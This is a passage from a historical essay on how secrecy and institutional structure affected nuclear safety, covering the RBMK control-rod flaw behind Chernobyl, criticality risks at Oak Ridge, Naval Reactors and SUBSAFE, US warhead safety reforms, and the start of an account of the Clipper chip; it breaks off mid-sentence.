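In the first draft of the RBMK, from 1965, the control rods had absorbers 7 metres long, enough to cover the full height of the core, and 68 rods were reserved for emergencies. By the final design, most absorbers were 5 metres long and only 21 rods were reserved for emergencies. The designers had also considered rods without graphite displacers, in channels cooled by a thin film of water. These rods could not have added reactivity in any position, but the designers rejected them because the design had not been tested enough.

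On 22 February 1977 NIKIET's chief design engineer proposed a way to offset the reactivity that the rods could add during a shutdown. Each reactor had a small group of shortened rods that entered the core from below. Under the proposal, an emergency signal would automatically move these rods up to absorb neutrons at the bottom of the core, where the other rods could strengthen the chain reaction. Most RBMKs, including Chernobyl's fourth reactor, never received this modification. The date suggests that the designers recognized the problem more than six years before the tests usually said to have revealed it.

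In 1980 NIKIET completed a study of how reactivity changed in the Chernobyl reactors, which engineers later used in the safety analysis for a planned extension of the station. The study identified several conditions that made an RBMK more dangerous:

- A higher flow of coolant made the reactor less stable.
- A smaller reactivity margin made almost all of its reactivity coefficients more positive.
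- Heavily used fuel could turn the overall effect of a rise in power from negative to positive.
- At low power, the peak in one part of the core could be more than ten times the average, and rods near it could be tens of times more effective than distant ones.

All four conditions were present on the night of the accident. Steinberg's commission concluded that the designers were well aware that these characteristics could be dangerous. It also thought they had never calculated how bad the consequences could be, and so did not realize they could be disastrous.

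Their approach to the margin supports this more charitable reading. In early 1983 both institutes approved a safety report for the planned extension that allowed a reactor to run below its normal minimum margin for up to three days with the chief engineer's permission. The report banned operation only below 10 rods, while Chernobyl's procedures set the limit at 15. The institutes would hardly have approved a lower limit if they had understood that a low margin could turn the shutdown system into a hazard.

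Chernobyl had its own serious accident on 9 September 1982, when a channel ruptured in the first reactor as it started up after an overhaul. According to LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction*, a Ukrainian news article based on security-service archives, radiation rose to ten times the permitted level at the station and a hundred times in nearby towns and villages. INSAG later wrote that this accident and the one at Leningrad had revealed major weaknesses in the RBMK and its operation. The two accidents led to very limited changes at most, and according to Chornobyl NPP, officials concealed both.

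### The rod tests of late 1983

When engineers start a new reactor, they move its control rods and measure how much reactivity each one adds or removes. In November and December 1983, they did this at Ignalina's first reactor in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's fourth, which exploded two and a half years later. In both reactors, they observed that rods lowered from their highest position briefly added reactivity, which is called the positive scram effect.

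The commissions supervising the two start-ups proposed limiting how far operators could raise the rods, redesigning them to remove the water below the displacer, and using the film-cooled channels that the designers had rejected. The fourth reactor entered service that December, and none of these changes was made before the accident.

The Kurchatov Institute gave a more alarming assessment in a letter of 23 December 1983. It described an ordinary event in which one of a station's two turbines switches off and the reactor drops to half power. Xenon then reduces the reactivity margin, and the top-to-bottom distribution of power becomes distorted. If the emergency system operated then, it could add reactivity. The institute thought a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

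Chernobyl's fourth reactor was in a similar state for much of 25 April 1986. It was running at half power, one turbine was off from 13:05, and at 15:20 the computer showed a margin of 16.8 rods. The institute had recognized that an emergency shutdown could be dangerous after a routine loss of power, though it had not predicted the exact conditions of the accident.

It asked for better rods, a careful study of how the existing ones would behave in accidents, and a temporary limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely. Steinberg's commission thought these measures might have prevented the disaster.

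### The letter of 2 February 1984

Six weeks later NIKIET, the design institute, sent its own letter about the rods, signed by its deputy head, Y. M. Cherkashov. Forgotten Chernobyl, a website about the disaster, has published an English translation. The site's introduction attributes the letter to operators at Ignalina, but the letterhead and signature show that it came from NIKIET.

The letterhead identifies the sender only as post box A-7291. Soviet organizations that did military or nuclear work often used box numbers to conceal their identities, even in official correspondence. The translator identified the sender as NIKIET and one of the recipients as the Kurchatov Institute. Two other recipients in Moscow remain unidentified. A box near Leningrad probably belonged to the Leningrad station, since NIKIET informed every station with RBMKs and the other four, Kursk, Smolensk, Ignalina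 and Chernobyl, appear by name. Chernobyl's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, is on the list. The use of box numbers did not stop the information from reaching the civilian stations.

Cherkashov explained correctly that a rod starting from the top pushed water out of the bottom of the core. He reported that engineers had already seen a slightly smaller effect at Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors. He said the effect occurred only when rods started from their highest position and the neutrons were concentrated towards the bottom of the core. According to him, it had never appeared when all the rods moved together, because up to a few dozen were always partly inserted and outweighed it. "Therefore, we deal with a known phenomenon," he wrote, adding that decisions about it had already been made.

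Both of his reassurances were too strong. INSAG later found that, with the core in its state on the night of the accident, the rods could shift the chain reaction downwards whatever the earlier distribution of neutrons. The claim that the effect had never appeared in a full shutdown is also doubtful. Volkov, the Kurchatov Institute's RBMK safety specialist, wrote in 1987 that the Ministry of Power had given too little attention to repeated, unusual alarms for high or rapidly rising power after emergency shutdowns. Dyatlov remembered similar alarms.

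An engineer could also reasonably have read the measurements in the letter as a small irregularity in a working system. A single manual rod added at most 0.01β of reactivity, and the 24 emergency rods together added 0.03β. A chain reaction can run away on its immediate neutrons only when reactivity exceeds 1β, more than thirty times the larger figure.

But the tests moved relatively few rods from the top, whereas the operators in 1986 had withdrawn nearly all 211. The effects of individual rods do not simply add up, because each rod changes the distribution of neutrons around the others, but a rough calculation shows how much the number of rods mattered. Together, 200 rods would add 0.25β if each added as much as the average emergency rod in the test, or 2β if each added the 0.01β measured for one manual rod.

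The engineers had also made their measurements in new cores, where losing coolant lowered reactivity. In a well-used core, the rods only had to raise the power enough to boil more water in the lower part of the core, and the steam could supply the rest of the 1β. The 0.03β figure therefore did not include the reactivity that steam could add in a well-used core.

Cherkashov proposed that operators should fully withdraw no more than 150 rods from the standard RBMK and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. He also suggested longer-term changes to the rods, and even a shorter core, which he said would save uranium as well as remove the effect. The limit would have reduced the danger but not eliminated it, because a rod inserted by half a metre still had 75 centimetres of water below its displacer. Steinberg's commission found that operators could have obeyed the limit with a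 margin of only three to five rods, less than the eight they had on the night of the accident.

Nobody put the limit into the operating procedures or explained the danger to the operators. INSAG found that many people had apparently believed the necessary conditions would never occur, and that the matter was then forgotten. In December 1984 a Soviet council on nuclear power approved plans to bring the existing RBMKs partly into line with safety standards, but its experts ignored some of the characteristics that later helped cause the accident.

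### What the KGB reported to the Party

During Chernobyl's construction, the KGB's economic counter-intelligence department had 17 agents and 58 informants at the site, according to LB.ua. They looked for spies and politically unreliable workers, but they also reported bad workmanship. In 1976 the KGB told the regional Communist Party committee that Bryukhanov had accepted defective pipes instead of returning them to the factory, and the factory continued to supply poor ones.

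Three years later the head of the Ukrainian KGB, Vitaliy Fedorchuk, sent the republic's Party leadership a detailed report on faulty waterproofing, defects in the turbine hall's frame and missing fire alarms. The Ukrainian Party leader, Volodymyr Shcherbytskyy, sent a coded telegram to the minister of power in Moscow suggesting another inspection. KGB officers also recorded 29 emergency shutdowns between the station's opening in 1977 and December 1981.

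These reports mostly concerned the building and its equipment, not the reactor's physics. In about 1983, however, the KGB recruited more agents among the staff, compiled a list of the RBMK's design flaws, and wrote a memorandum about its extremely low safety standards. In August 1984 it warned the regional committee about careless maintenance and damage to the load-bearing structures around the third reactor.

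LB.ua is unreliable on the engineering, since it repeats without correction a claim that the reactor was made in the United States. It also gives no details of the flaws on the 1983 list, which may or may not have included the shutdown rods. If its account of the archives is accurate, though, the KGB had gathered safety information from inside the station and sent it to Party officials instead of the specialists who could have assessed it. After the explosion, KGB officers first looked for sabotage. By 7 May 1986 the KGB's technical experts had blamed the staff, despite the agency's earlier warnings about the design.

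### What secrecy kept from people who needed it

The Leningrad accident is the best evidence for the argument that secrecy caused the Chernobyl disaster. It was a precursor, and some people in the weapons ministry understood that the design was at fault, but the operators of similar reactors did not learn this. INSAG attributed the Chernobyl staff's ignorance to poor communication between the organizations that ran the stations. Chornobyl NPP says that the designers deliberately withheld important safety information from the staff.

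Chornobyl NPP attributes the concealment of accidents to political prestige and the claim that Soviet reactors were the best in the world. Protecting military secrets was probably not the motive, since none of these accounts identifies anything about the Leningrad failure that could have helped an enemy build a weapon. The division between the ministries also made concealment easier, because the people who investigated a failure did not have to answer to the people who would operate the next reactor.

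Secrecy also protected the design from independent criticism. INSAG thought that a proper independent review would surely have found the defects, and events after the accident give this some support. Once the Soviet delegation in Vienna had released data about the core, foreign analysts worked out that the rods could have added reactivity, which the delegation had not mentioned. But the analysts knew that a reactor had exploded and that the official explanation did not fit. A reviewer in 1980 would have lacked these clues but would have had the designers' calculations.

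In the early 1980s, some Soviet specialists wanted a more critical assessment of reactor safety, but according to Chornobyl NPP, the authorities and nuclear industry leaders blocked it. Blocking it had much the same effect as classification, because the designers never had to defend their assumptions to anyone who did not share them.

### What people did with the information they had

NIKIET, the Kurchatov Institute and the start-up commissions all knew about the rod effect by early 1984, and NIKIET had told the stations, so secrecy does not explain why the warning failed. The designers were not the only ones who knew about the void coefficient either, since engineers had measured it at Leningrad and Chernobyl. Steinberg's commission blamed the designers, the operating organizations and the regulator for not taking its large positive values seriously.

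The station directors had the information about the rods but could not make important technical decisions without the approval of the chief designer, the scientific supervisor and the regulator. The designers could block a decision but carried no legal responsibility for the result. The directors' lack of authority may explain why no station redesigned its rods. It is a weaker excuse for not limiting how far operators could withdraw them, because the designers had proposed that limit themselves.

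Production took priority over safety from the start. When planners compared three reactors for Chernobyl in 1967, the RBMK ranked worst on engineering and economic grounds, but its equipment was easier to obtain. The two ministries first chose a gas-cooled reactor, then switched to the RBMK in 1969. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that Soviet factories could not mass-produce the steel vessels needed for the main alternative, a pressurized-water reactor. The government wanted nuclear power quickly so that it could export more oil and gas.

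The same priorities shaped the shutdown system. NIKIET's designers wrote that the usual rapid insertion of the rods in an emergency was unacceptable where a station supplied a large share of its grid's electricity. They designed the RBMK to reduce its power in a controlled way and keep running where possible, and planned to drop all the rods only if the station lost power completely. Steinberg's commission concluded that the designers had judged an emergency system by how well it served the grid instead of how well it protected the reactor. The large void coefficient also came partly from an economic aim, to get as much energy as possible from each load of fuel.

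The designers lacked some of the knowledge they needed to assess the danger. Three-dimensional computer models that could show how an RBMK would behave in an accident became available only shortly before 1986, and Soviet computers were badly out of date. Chornobyl NPP says that the Soviet Union spent less than a tenth as much as the United States on demonstrating that its nuclear stations were safe. More openness could not have revealed calculations that nobody had made, though it might have brought in better methods from abroad.

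The regulator was too weak to get the RBMK's defects corrected. Even after it left the weapons ministry, it remained part of the same government apparatus that built the stations and produced the electricity. It had no law on nuclear power to enforce and too few staff and resources of its own. A government commission concluded in May 1986 that the regulator had acted indecisively and failed to stop violations. The commission also blamed the Ministry of Power for tolerating the defects and the weapons ministry for not correcting them, but the authorities published only its criticism of the station's managers.

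The Soviet response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania is further evidence that access to information was not enough. American engineers and regulators made extensive changes after the accident, and the lessons were openly available to other countries. The IAEA's director general wrote in 1992 that the Soviet Union had not acted on them. It had not systematically studied operating experience, strengthened operator training or paid enough attention to how people interacted with their controls. The leaders of the Soviet nuclear industry had decided that the lessons did not apply to them. According to Chornobyl NPP, they had declared that "such accident was impossible under socialism".

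### Schmid's case against a single cause

Schmid argues that none of the usual explanations for the Chernobyl disaster is sufficient. She says in *Sonja Schmid on Chernobyl* (Kuzma 2016) that human error, the reactor's design and the failures of the Soviet system "interacted in a very unfortunate way". People will always make mistakes, so an industry in which an operator's error alone could cause such a disaster would be in serious trouble. If the operators did follow their instructions, the people who wrote them must have made a mistake, which raises the question of who was responsible for those instructions.

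She does not think a design flaw is a complete explanation either, because every technology has imperfections and its operators learn to work around them. Soviet operators especially needed this skill because their instruments were so unreliable that they had to judge whether an alarm was real. She also rejects the idea that the Soviet system was simply too rigid. People had to improvise in daily life, even to buy groceries, and were unlikely to stop doing so in a control room.

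Her argument also applies to secrecy, which was one of several causes of the accident. Soviet officials had reasons to emphasize causes outside their own organizations. When the Politburo discussed the accident on 3 July 1986, representatives of different agencies tried to shift blame onto one another, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of Soviet and American documents. Blaming secrecy in general can also deflect blame, because it does not identify the people who received the warnings and failed to act.

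Secrecy most clearly affected the operators, who could not work around a fault in the shutdown rods if they did not know it existed. It explains much less about the designers, who knew of the fault and had several possible remedies. Within six weeks of the accident, the authorities had announced that operators would keep all the ordinary rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core, which removed almost all the water beneath the displacers. Engineers could do this without new rods, by adjusting the switches that set the rods' highest position.

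## How classified American nuclear programmes handled hazards

The United States has also classified its nuclear weapons and naval reactor programmes. No American nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident, and by 2003 the Navy's reactors had powered its ships for more than 128 million miles without a reactor accident. These programmes had need-to-know rules too, so their staff needed another way to learn about hazards and get them fixed. They did this badly at first. During the Second World War, workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were preparing to handle material that could have killed them, and the people who understood the danger worked at another site.

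### Enriched uranium at Oak Ridge

The plants at Oak Ridge separated uranium-235, the isotope needed for the bomb, from ordinary uranium. If enough uranium-235 comes together, a chain reaction starts without any detonator, and the radiation can kill people nearby. Senior managers knew that they were separating isotopes but not how the bomb worked, and most of their workers did not know what they were making.

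In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk about his time as a young physicist on the project, Feynman describes how Los Alamos learned of the danger at Oak Ridge. Chemists there kept mismeasuring the uranium-235 in their samples, even though Los Alamos had sent them instructions. The physicist Emilio Segrè wanted to see what they were doing. The Army refused at first, because its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place, but he insisted. As he walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium nitrate solution and asked if they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would. He asked whether it would explode, which had not occurred to them. According to Feynman, the Army's first reaction was that it should never have let the information reach Oak Ridge, because now everyone was upset.

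Army officers had considered the risk. They knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, about 20 kilograms as Feynman remembered it, and that the plant would never hold that much. But they did not know that water slows neutrons down and makes them far better at splitting uranium-235. By Feynman's rough figure, a chain reaction in water needs only a hundredth as much material. The physicists at Los Alamos knew about slow neutrons but not how Oak Ridge stored its uranium. Szilard had complained about compartmentalization for the same reason.

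Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Segrè to go through the whole Oak Ridge plant and note where uranium would collect. Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be kept together, one for solutions and the other for dry powder in boxes. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall, which were close enough to add to the danger. Workers could reduce the danger simply by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keeping the boxes farther apart.

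A colonel at Oak Ridge wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without telling them how neutrons behaved. Feynman replied that the staff could not follow a set of rules unless they understood how it all worked. He added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. Oppenheimer had told him to give that warning if certain technically able people were missing from the meeting. They were present, but Feynman used the warning to argue against the secrecy rule. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed.

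The engineers' response suggests that Feynman was right. They set up groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plant. When he returned a few months later, they had finished plans for a new one, designed so that no single stuck valve would let a dangerous amount of uranium build up. Feynman could not read the blueprints, so he pointed at a symbol and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and discovered that he had found a flaw. A list of limits for the existing tanks and boxes would not have helped them design a new plant. People who have to change equipment usually need to know the reasons for its limits, even though an operator may need only the limits themselves.

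Feynman told this story decades later to amuse an audience, and the printed version has mistakes, such as giving the decimal value of 1/243 as that of 1/273 in another anecdote. Other accounts add little independent support. *Richard Feynman*, a history page from the Energy Department's OSTI, quotes Feynman's own words on how he joined the project. *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*, on the local visitor site Explore Oak Ridge, dates the trip to 1944 and places it at the Y-12 plant. Historians can check the story against the Army's official history of the project, which runs to 36 volumes, all now public, according to FAS. The hazard follows from well-established physics, but the account of the five-minute decision depends on Feynman's memory.

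If Feynman remembered correctly, two things made up for the lack of openness: Los Alamos could refuse to take responsibility for the plant, and a local officer could relax the secrecy rule on the spot. Neither would have helped if Segrè had not happened to see the container while he was at Oak Ridge to correct measurements.

Feynman also described a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to tell them what they were working on, and they finished nine in the next three months. Feynman had recently taken charge of the group, so better management may account for some of the improvement. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with General Groves's belief that people worked better when they knew only their own tasks.

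### Rickover's authority over naval reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors, the office that runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, in 1948 and directed it for almost 34 years. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an order preserving the powers Rickover had built up, and Congress later wrote them into law. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up, Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman, then the director of Naval Reactors, explained these powers to the House Science Committee (*Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, 2003).

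The director is a four-star admiral who serves for eight years and has decision-making positions in both the Navy and the Energy Department. He controls the reactors from design to disposal, sets and enforces the safety standards, and oversees the training of the crews. His authority comes from statute, so it does not depend on the fleet commanders, who want the ships at sea, or on the companies that build the ships.

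Captains of nuclear-powered ships must report to him regularly on their reactors. About 50 people report to him directly, and he receives a copy of every recommended action before his staff issue it. When staff members disagree, he hears the facts from both sides. Bowman said that he gave a minority opinion the same weight as the consensus and that nobody feared punishment for disagreeing, though his own subordinates were best placed to dispute the second claim.

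The organization also keeps designers and operators close together. New engineers at headquarters spend two weeks at a working training reactor, six months on a nuclear engineering course at one of the laboratories and three weeks at a shipyard. An engineer who helps design a component may be responsible for the same system years later. The Soviet Union divided design and operation between two ministries, and the ministry that designed the RBMK did not tell the operators why the Leningrad reactor had failed.

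Naval Reactors therefore relies on independent authority and mandatory reporting within a closed organization, with much less criticism from outside. The director both builds the reactors and judges their safety. A small group of safety analysts, who also work for the director, checks that staff are not getting used to hazards they should be fixing and compares the Navy's practices with those of the civilian nuclear regulator.

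In 2003 the Navy had 103 reactors, as many as the United States had commercial power reactors. Its nuclear ships had been running since 1953, and Bowman said they had caused no measurable harm to human health or the environment. He was judging his own programme, but a serious release of radioactivity would have been difficult to hide on ships that had called at more than 150 ports in over 50 countries. However, the record covers only reactor accidents. Two of the Navy's nuclear submarines have sunk, and the Navy believes that in one of them the reactor shut down when the crew needed its power to reach the surface.

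### The loss of the Thresher and SUBSAFE

That submarine was USS Thresher, which sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave the committee the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment to stop the water. Salt spray then short-circuited electrical parts, and the reactor shut down. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice had probably blocked the air pipes.

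The Navy had a warning about the joints. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During her last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. They found 14 per cent below standard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 of the joints were below standard. The schedule had limited the search for bad joints, and Sullivan's account contains no evidence that secrecy was to blame.

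The Navy immediately restricted how deep its submarines could dive, and within two months it created the Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE. The programme is meant only to keep water out of a submarine and make sure the submarine can recover if water gets in. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and reactor safety.

Officials can certify a submarine only if they have evidence that its design, materials, construction and testing meet the requirements. The shipyard's reputation and the crew's confidence do not count as evidence. Workers sign records of what they did, and reviewers who did not do the work check those records. If a record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it.

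Three separate offices take part in certification. Programme managers look after cost and schedule, engineers with formal technical authority set the standards and approve any exceptions, and a safety office audits the work. Any of them can halt certification until the others have resolved its concern, so a programme manager who is running late cannot decide alone that a doubtful joint is good enough. Cleared people outside the project can inspect the records, which are closed to the public, and have the power to act on what they find.

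Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, an average of one every three years. In the forty years from the creation of SUBSAFE to Sullivan's testimony it lost one, USS Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE-certified and sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the programme, says no certified submarine has been lost.

Scorpion was uncertified because the Navy allowed exceptions. When it urgently needed a submarine, the Navy could postpone some of the safety work until a later overhaul and limit the vessel to shallower dives, according to a letter quoted in the Congressional Record (1999). A confidential memorandum of 5 April 1968, the month before Scorpion sank, shows that the Navy did not expect to certify her fully until 1974.

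The loss of Scorpion is weak evidence that certification saves lives. NAVSEA says the cause is unknown, and Sullivan thought the evidence pointed to something SUBSAFE would not have prevented. The comparison with earlier decades is more persuasive. At the old rate of loss, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines between 1963 and 2003. But that rate includes early submarines and two world wars, and is not adjusted for the number of vessels at sea. Some of the improvement would probably have come anyway, as better designs replaced old ones.

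The programme also deteriorated when things went well. In the mid-1980s, audits and a series of failures led the Navy to review it, and senior reviewers found that past success had made people complacent. Staff had started to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. In 1985 the Navy made the safety office independent within the submarine directorate. The Navy also requires annual training in which staff watch a video about Thresher and listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

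Sullivan and Bowman gave the committee somewhat different advice. Sullivan said safety organizations needed enough authority and freedom to resist outside pressure. Bowman did not want a separate safety department imposing its views on everyone, because he thought safety should be part of every engineer's job. They were describing different organizations. Naval Reactors as a whole was already independent of the people who used its reactors, while the submarine builders needed a check on their own managers.

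### Nuclear weapons and the rival laboratories

Two American laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, compete to design nuclear explosives, and a third, Sandia, integrates them into complete weapons. Scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore hold clearances, so they can examine each other's secret designs. They have the expertise to find mistakes and a professional interest in doing so. This partly answers Quist's concern that a classified project may have too few qualified reviewers.

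For decades the laboratories could also settle arguments by exploding a weapon underground. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) calls a nuclear test "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'" of a design. After the United States stopped testing in 1992, the laboratories relied much more on expert review, both within each laboratory and between rival ones. Yet the National Academies found that Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance for most of these reviews, including when to hold them, who should take part and how to act on the findings. The laboratories had also held no full design competition for a nuclear explosive since 1992, so they had less practice at the rivalry the system depended on.

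Even good reviewers help little if nobody acts on their findings. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to examine the safety of the nuclear arsenal: Sidney Drell of Stanford, who chaired the panel; John Foster, a former director of Livermore; and Charles Townes of Berkeley. Their report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), found that serious problems had gone unattended for years after people in the programme learned of them.

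The panel considered two kinds of accident, and engineers had remedies for both. A fire or crash could send a stray electrical signal that set off a nuclear explosion, or it could detonate the conventional explosive around the plutonium and scatter radioactive dust.

Sandia's remedy for the electrical problem, called enhanced nuclear detonation safety, placed two switches known as strong links between the outside world and the weapon's firing parts. One needs a coded input from an operator, and the other needs the motion of the weapon's intended flight. The panel thought a single link would fail in less than one accident in a thousand. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than one in a million. The weapon cannot detonate without a third component, the weak link, which breaks under extreme heat or crushing before the strong links can fail.

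Using an insensitive explosive in warheads reduced the risk that an accident would scatter plutonium. Ordinary explosive could detonate after an impact at roughly 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needed more than 1,200. But the insensitive explosive held only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, which made warheads heavier.

The panel's report and the earlier government reviews it cites show how slowly these improvements reached the weapons:

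- **1968:** Officials set a limit of one chance in a million that a warhead would detonate prematurely in an accident.
- **1972:** Sandia developed the strong and weak links.
- **1974:** The first warnings came about SRAM-A, a nuclear missile that bombers carried on alert.
- **1977:** The first bomb with the new electrical system entered service.
- **1984:** The government began to modify older weapons.
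- **June 1990:** Defense Secretary Dick Cheney announced that SRAM-A would come off the alert bombers.

At the start of 1990, about half the weapons in the arsenal had the electrical system and a quarter had insensitive explosive. In 1985, a presidential task group had called it "distressing" to wait until 1984 for modifications that engineers had identified in 1973. The SRAM-A missile stayed on alert for 16 years after the first warnings.

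### Bob Peurifoy's campaign at Sandia

Bob Peurifoy joined Sandia in 1952 and, according to PBS's *The Accident Report*, became its leading advocate for weapon safety. He was one of the engineers best able to prevent nuclear weapons accidents, but he later wrote that for years he had not known about many of them because he had no access to the information. He had been at Sandia for two decades when he became director of weapon development in 1973 and read the military's accident reports, which he said "scared the hell out of me".

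In 1974 Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, put their concerns in writing and recommended that the government modify or retire many older weapons. Defense officials replied that the size of the problem was not obvious and commissioned studies. Peurifoy's colleague Stan Spray then took damaged weapon parts to briefings to show, for instance, that fire could char a circuit board and turn its insulating material into a conductor. Bill Stevens, who headed Sandia's nuclear safety department, estimated that the group had briefed about 5,000 people by 1990, perhaps a third of them from outside Sandia.

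By then many cleared people had heard the warning, much as every RBMK station had received NIKIET's letter about the control rods, so lack of information was no longer the main obstacle. Peurifoy had no authority over weapons already in service, but new ones could not enter the arsenal without his signature. The journalist Eric Schlosser, who interviewed him at length, reports that he refused to sign for any new weapon that lacked the safety devices. Most new designs from the mid-1970s onwards included them, while older weapons remained in service without them. New weapons were also easier and cheaper to change, but the difference suggests that a veto achieved more than hundreds of briefings.

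The Drell panel found other reasons for the delay. During the Cold War, designers had competed to get the most explosive power from the least weight, and the programme for improving old weapons had given priority to building new ones. Most members of two existing safety groups reported to the military service that would use the weapon, so causing trouble could hurt their careers. The Energy Department's senior post for nuclear weapons had gone more than three years without a permanent holder.

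The safety concerns reached cabinet level partly by luck. Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in 1989, heard Peurifoy's briefing and asked what the energy secretary, James Watkins, thought about it. Peurifoy said Watkins was unaware of the concerns. Glenn promised to tell him, and Watkins later took the matter to Cheney. The dispute became public in May 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) describes a Senate hearing at which Energy Department officials said that all the weapons were now safe, but the directors of the three laboratories undercut that claim in their testimony. Cheney acted on the concerns the following month.

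The House Armed Services Committee report notes that SRAM-A came off alert only after public disclosure of the problem. Publicity may not have been the only reason, since the end of the Cold War also made the missile easier to give up. But the case is a problem for the argument that cleared insiders can replace public scrutiny, because insiders had correctly identified the danger and for 16 years their warnings were not enough to get the missile taken off alert.

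The panel wanted a formal way to ensure that such disagreements reached senior officials. It proposed a "Red Team" for every nuclear weapon to challenge the design and the way crews handled the weapon. Los Alamos and Livermore would each chair the reviews of the other's weapons, and no member could belong to the team that had developed the weapon under review. If the reviewers and designers could not agree, the reviewers could go directly to the secretaries of defense and energy. The panel also wanted to require designers to show that a weapon was safe, rather than let them rely on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

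The panel could report almost all of this without revealing a secret. It put its discussion of individual weapons in a classified section and published the rest, so outsiders could read how the process had failed without learning how to build a warhead. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) printed an extract for a wider scientific audience.

Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, was more reassuring, telling Congress in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* that the arsenal's nuclear safety record over 45 years was perfect. It was perfect in that no accident had caused a nuclear explosion, but some had come close. Drell later said that when a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, a single switch prevented one of its bombs from exploding at full power. In 1980 a bomber loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire in North Dakota, and the wind happened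 to blow the flames away from them. Livermore's director told a closed Senate hearing that the result could otherwise have been worse than Chernobyl.

### Money, stable technology and slow change

Money helped. Bowman said that his engineers asked for more time or funds when a sound solution required them, and would not let cost or schedule outweigh technical judgment. The weapons programme was also expensive, but safety had a lower priority in its budget. In 1979 the Pentagon agreed to modify some older bombs, provided that the cost did not interfere with buying new weapons. Work on one of the most widely used bombs began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out.

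The weapons factories were also secret and also had a large military customer, but their safety record was much worse than that of Naval Reactors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*, congressional investigators found in the Reagan years that safety problems at the Energy Department's main production sites endangered workers and people living nearby. One panel member said production and safety goals there invariably conflicted. Naval Reactors belonged partly to the same department, but its director had his own legal authority and a long term of office. Authority was not the only difference, because the factories were also old and struggling to meet the demands of a weapons build-up.

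Part of the Navy's success comes from its choice of reactor. Bowman described the Navy's pressurized-water reactors as self-regulating, meaning their physics tends to correct a disturbance. The physics of an RBMK at low power tended to amplify one. A well-run organization could have operated RBMKs more safely than the Soviet Union did, but it would have had less room for mistakes than the Navy.

The Navy also had time to learn. Naval Reactors based its procedures on more than fifty years of experience at sea, and its senior managers averaged more than 25 years in the programme. SUBSAFE's officials changed their certification criteria 37 times in the first 11 years, then collected them in a manual that was still the basis of the programme in 2003. They could keep refining the same rules because each new class of submarine faced the same basic danger, flooding at depth.

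Safety rules work less well when experts have misunderstood the hazard. In the late 1980s, faster computers let weapon designers simulate accidental explosions in three dimensions for the first time. The Drell panel reported that the older two-dimensional models were sometimes misleading, and that some warheads were more likely to detonate accidentally than anyone had believed. Reporting rules could not have revealed this earlier, because nobody in any compartment knew it.

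Drell continued to argue for outside checks long after the panel finished its work. In 2012 he, former secretary of state George Shultz and a third expert called for independent regulation and rigorous peer review of every nuclear programme, military or civilian, according to *Experts call for strong regulation and peer review* (2012).

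## The Clipper chip: a secret design tested by outsiders

In 1993 the US government let five outside cryptographers examine the cipher in Clipper, an encryption chip whose design was secret. They judged the cipher strong, and later public research largely agreed. But they postponed their verdict on the mechanism that gave officials access to encrypted messages. In 1994 a researcher outside the programme showed how to defeat that mechanism.

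### What the government proposed

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a secret number that the recipient needs to unscramble it. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the usual civilian cipher. The government feared criminals would use the device to escape wiretaps, as the cryptographer Matt Blaze recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, hurriedly planned an alternative. AT&T agreed to adopt it, and the government agreed to buy a significant number of the new devices.

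The White House (1993) announced the Clipper chip in April. The chip used Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher. Its tamper-resistant hardware let customers use Skipjack without learning how it worked. Companies did not have to adopt Clipper, but they needed an arms-control licence to export other strong encryption.

The government called its access system key escrow, a term few people had connected with cryptography before, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Every chip had its own permanent unit key. Two federal agencies would each hold half of this key and release their halves only for an authorized wiretap.

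Each conversation also had a temporary key, the session key. Before the conversation began, the sender's chip transmitted a block of 128 bits (ones and zeros) called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). It contained:

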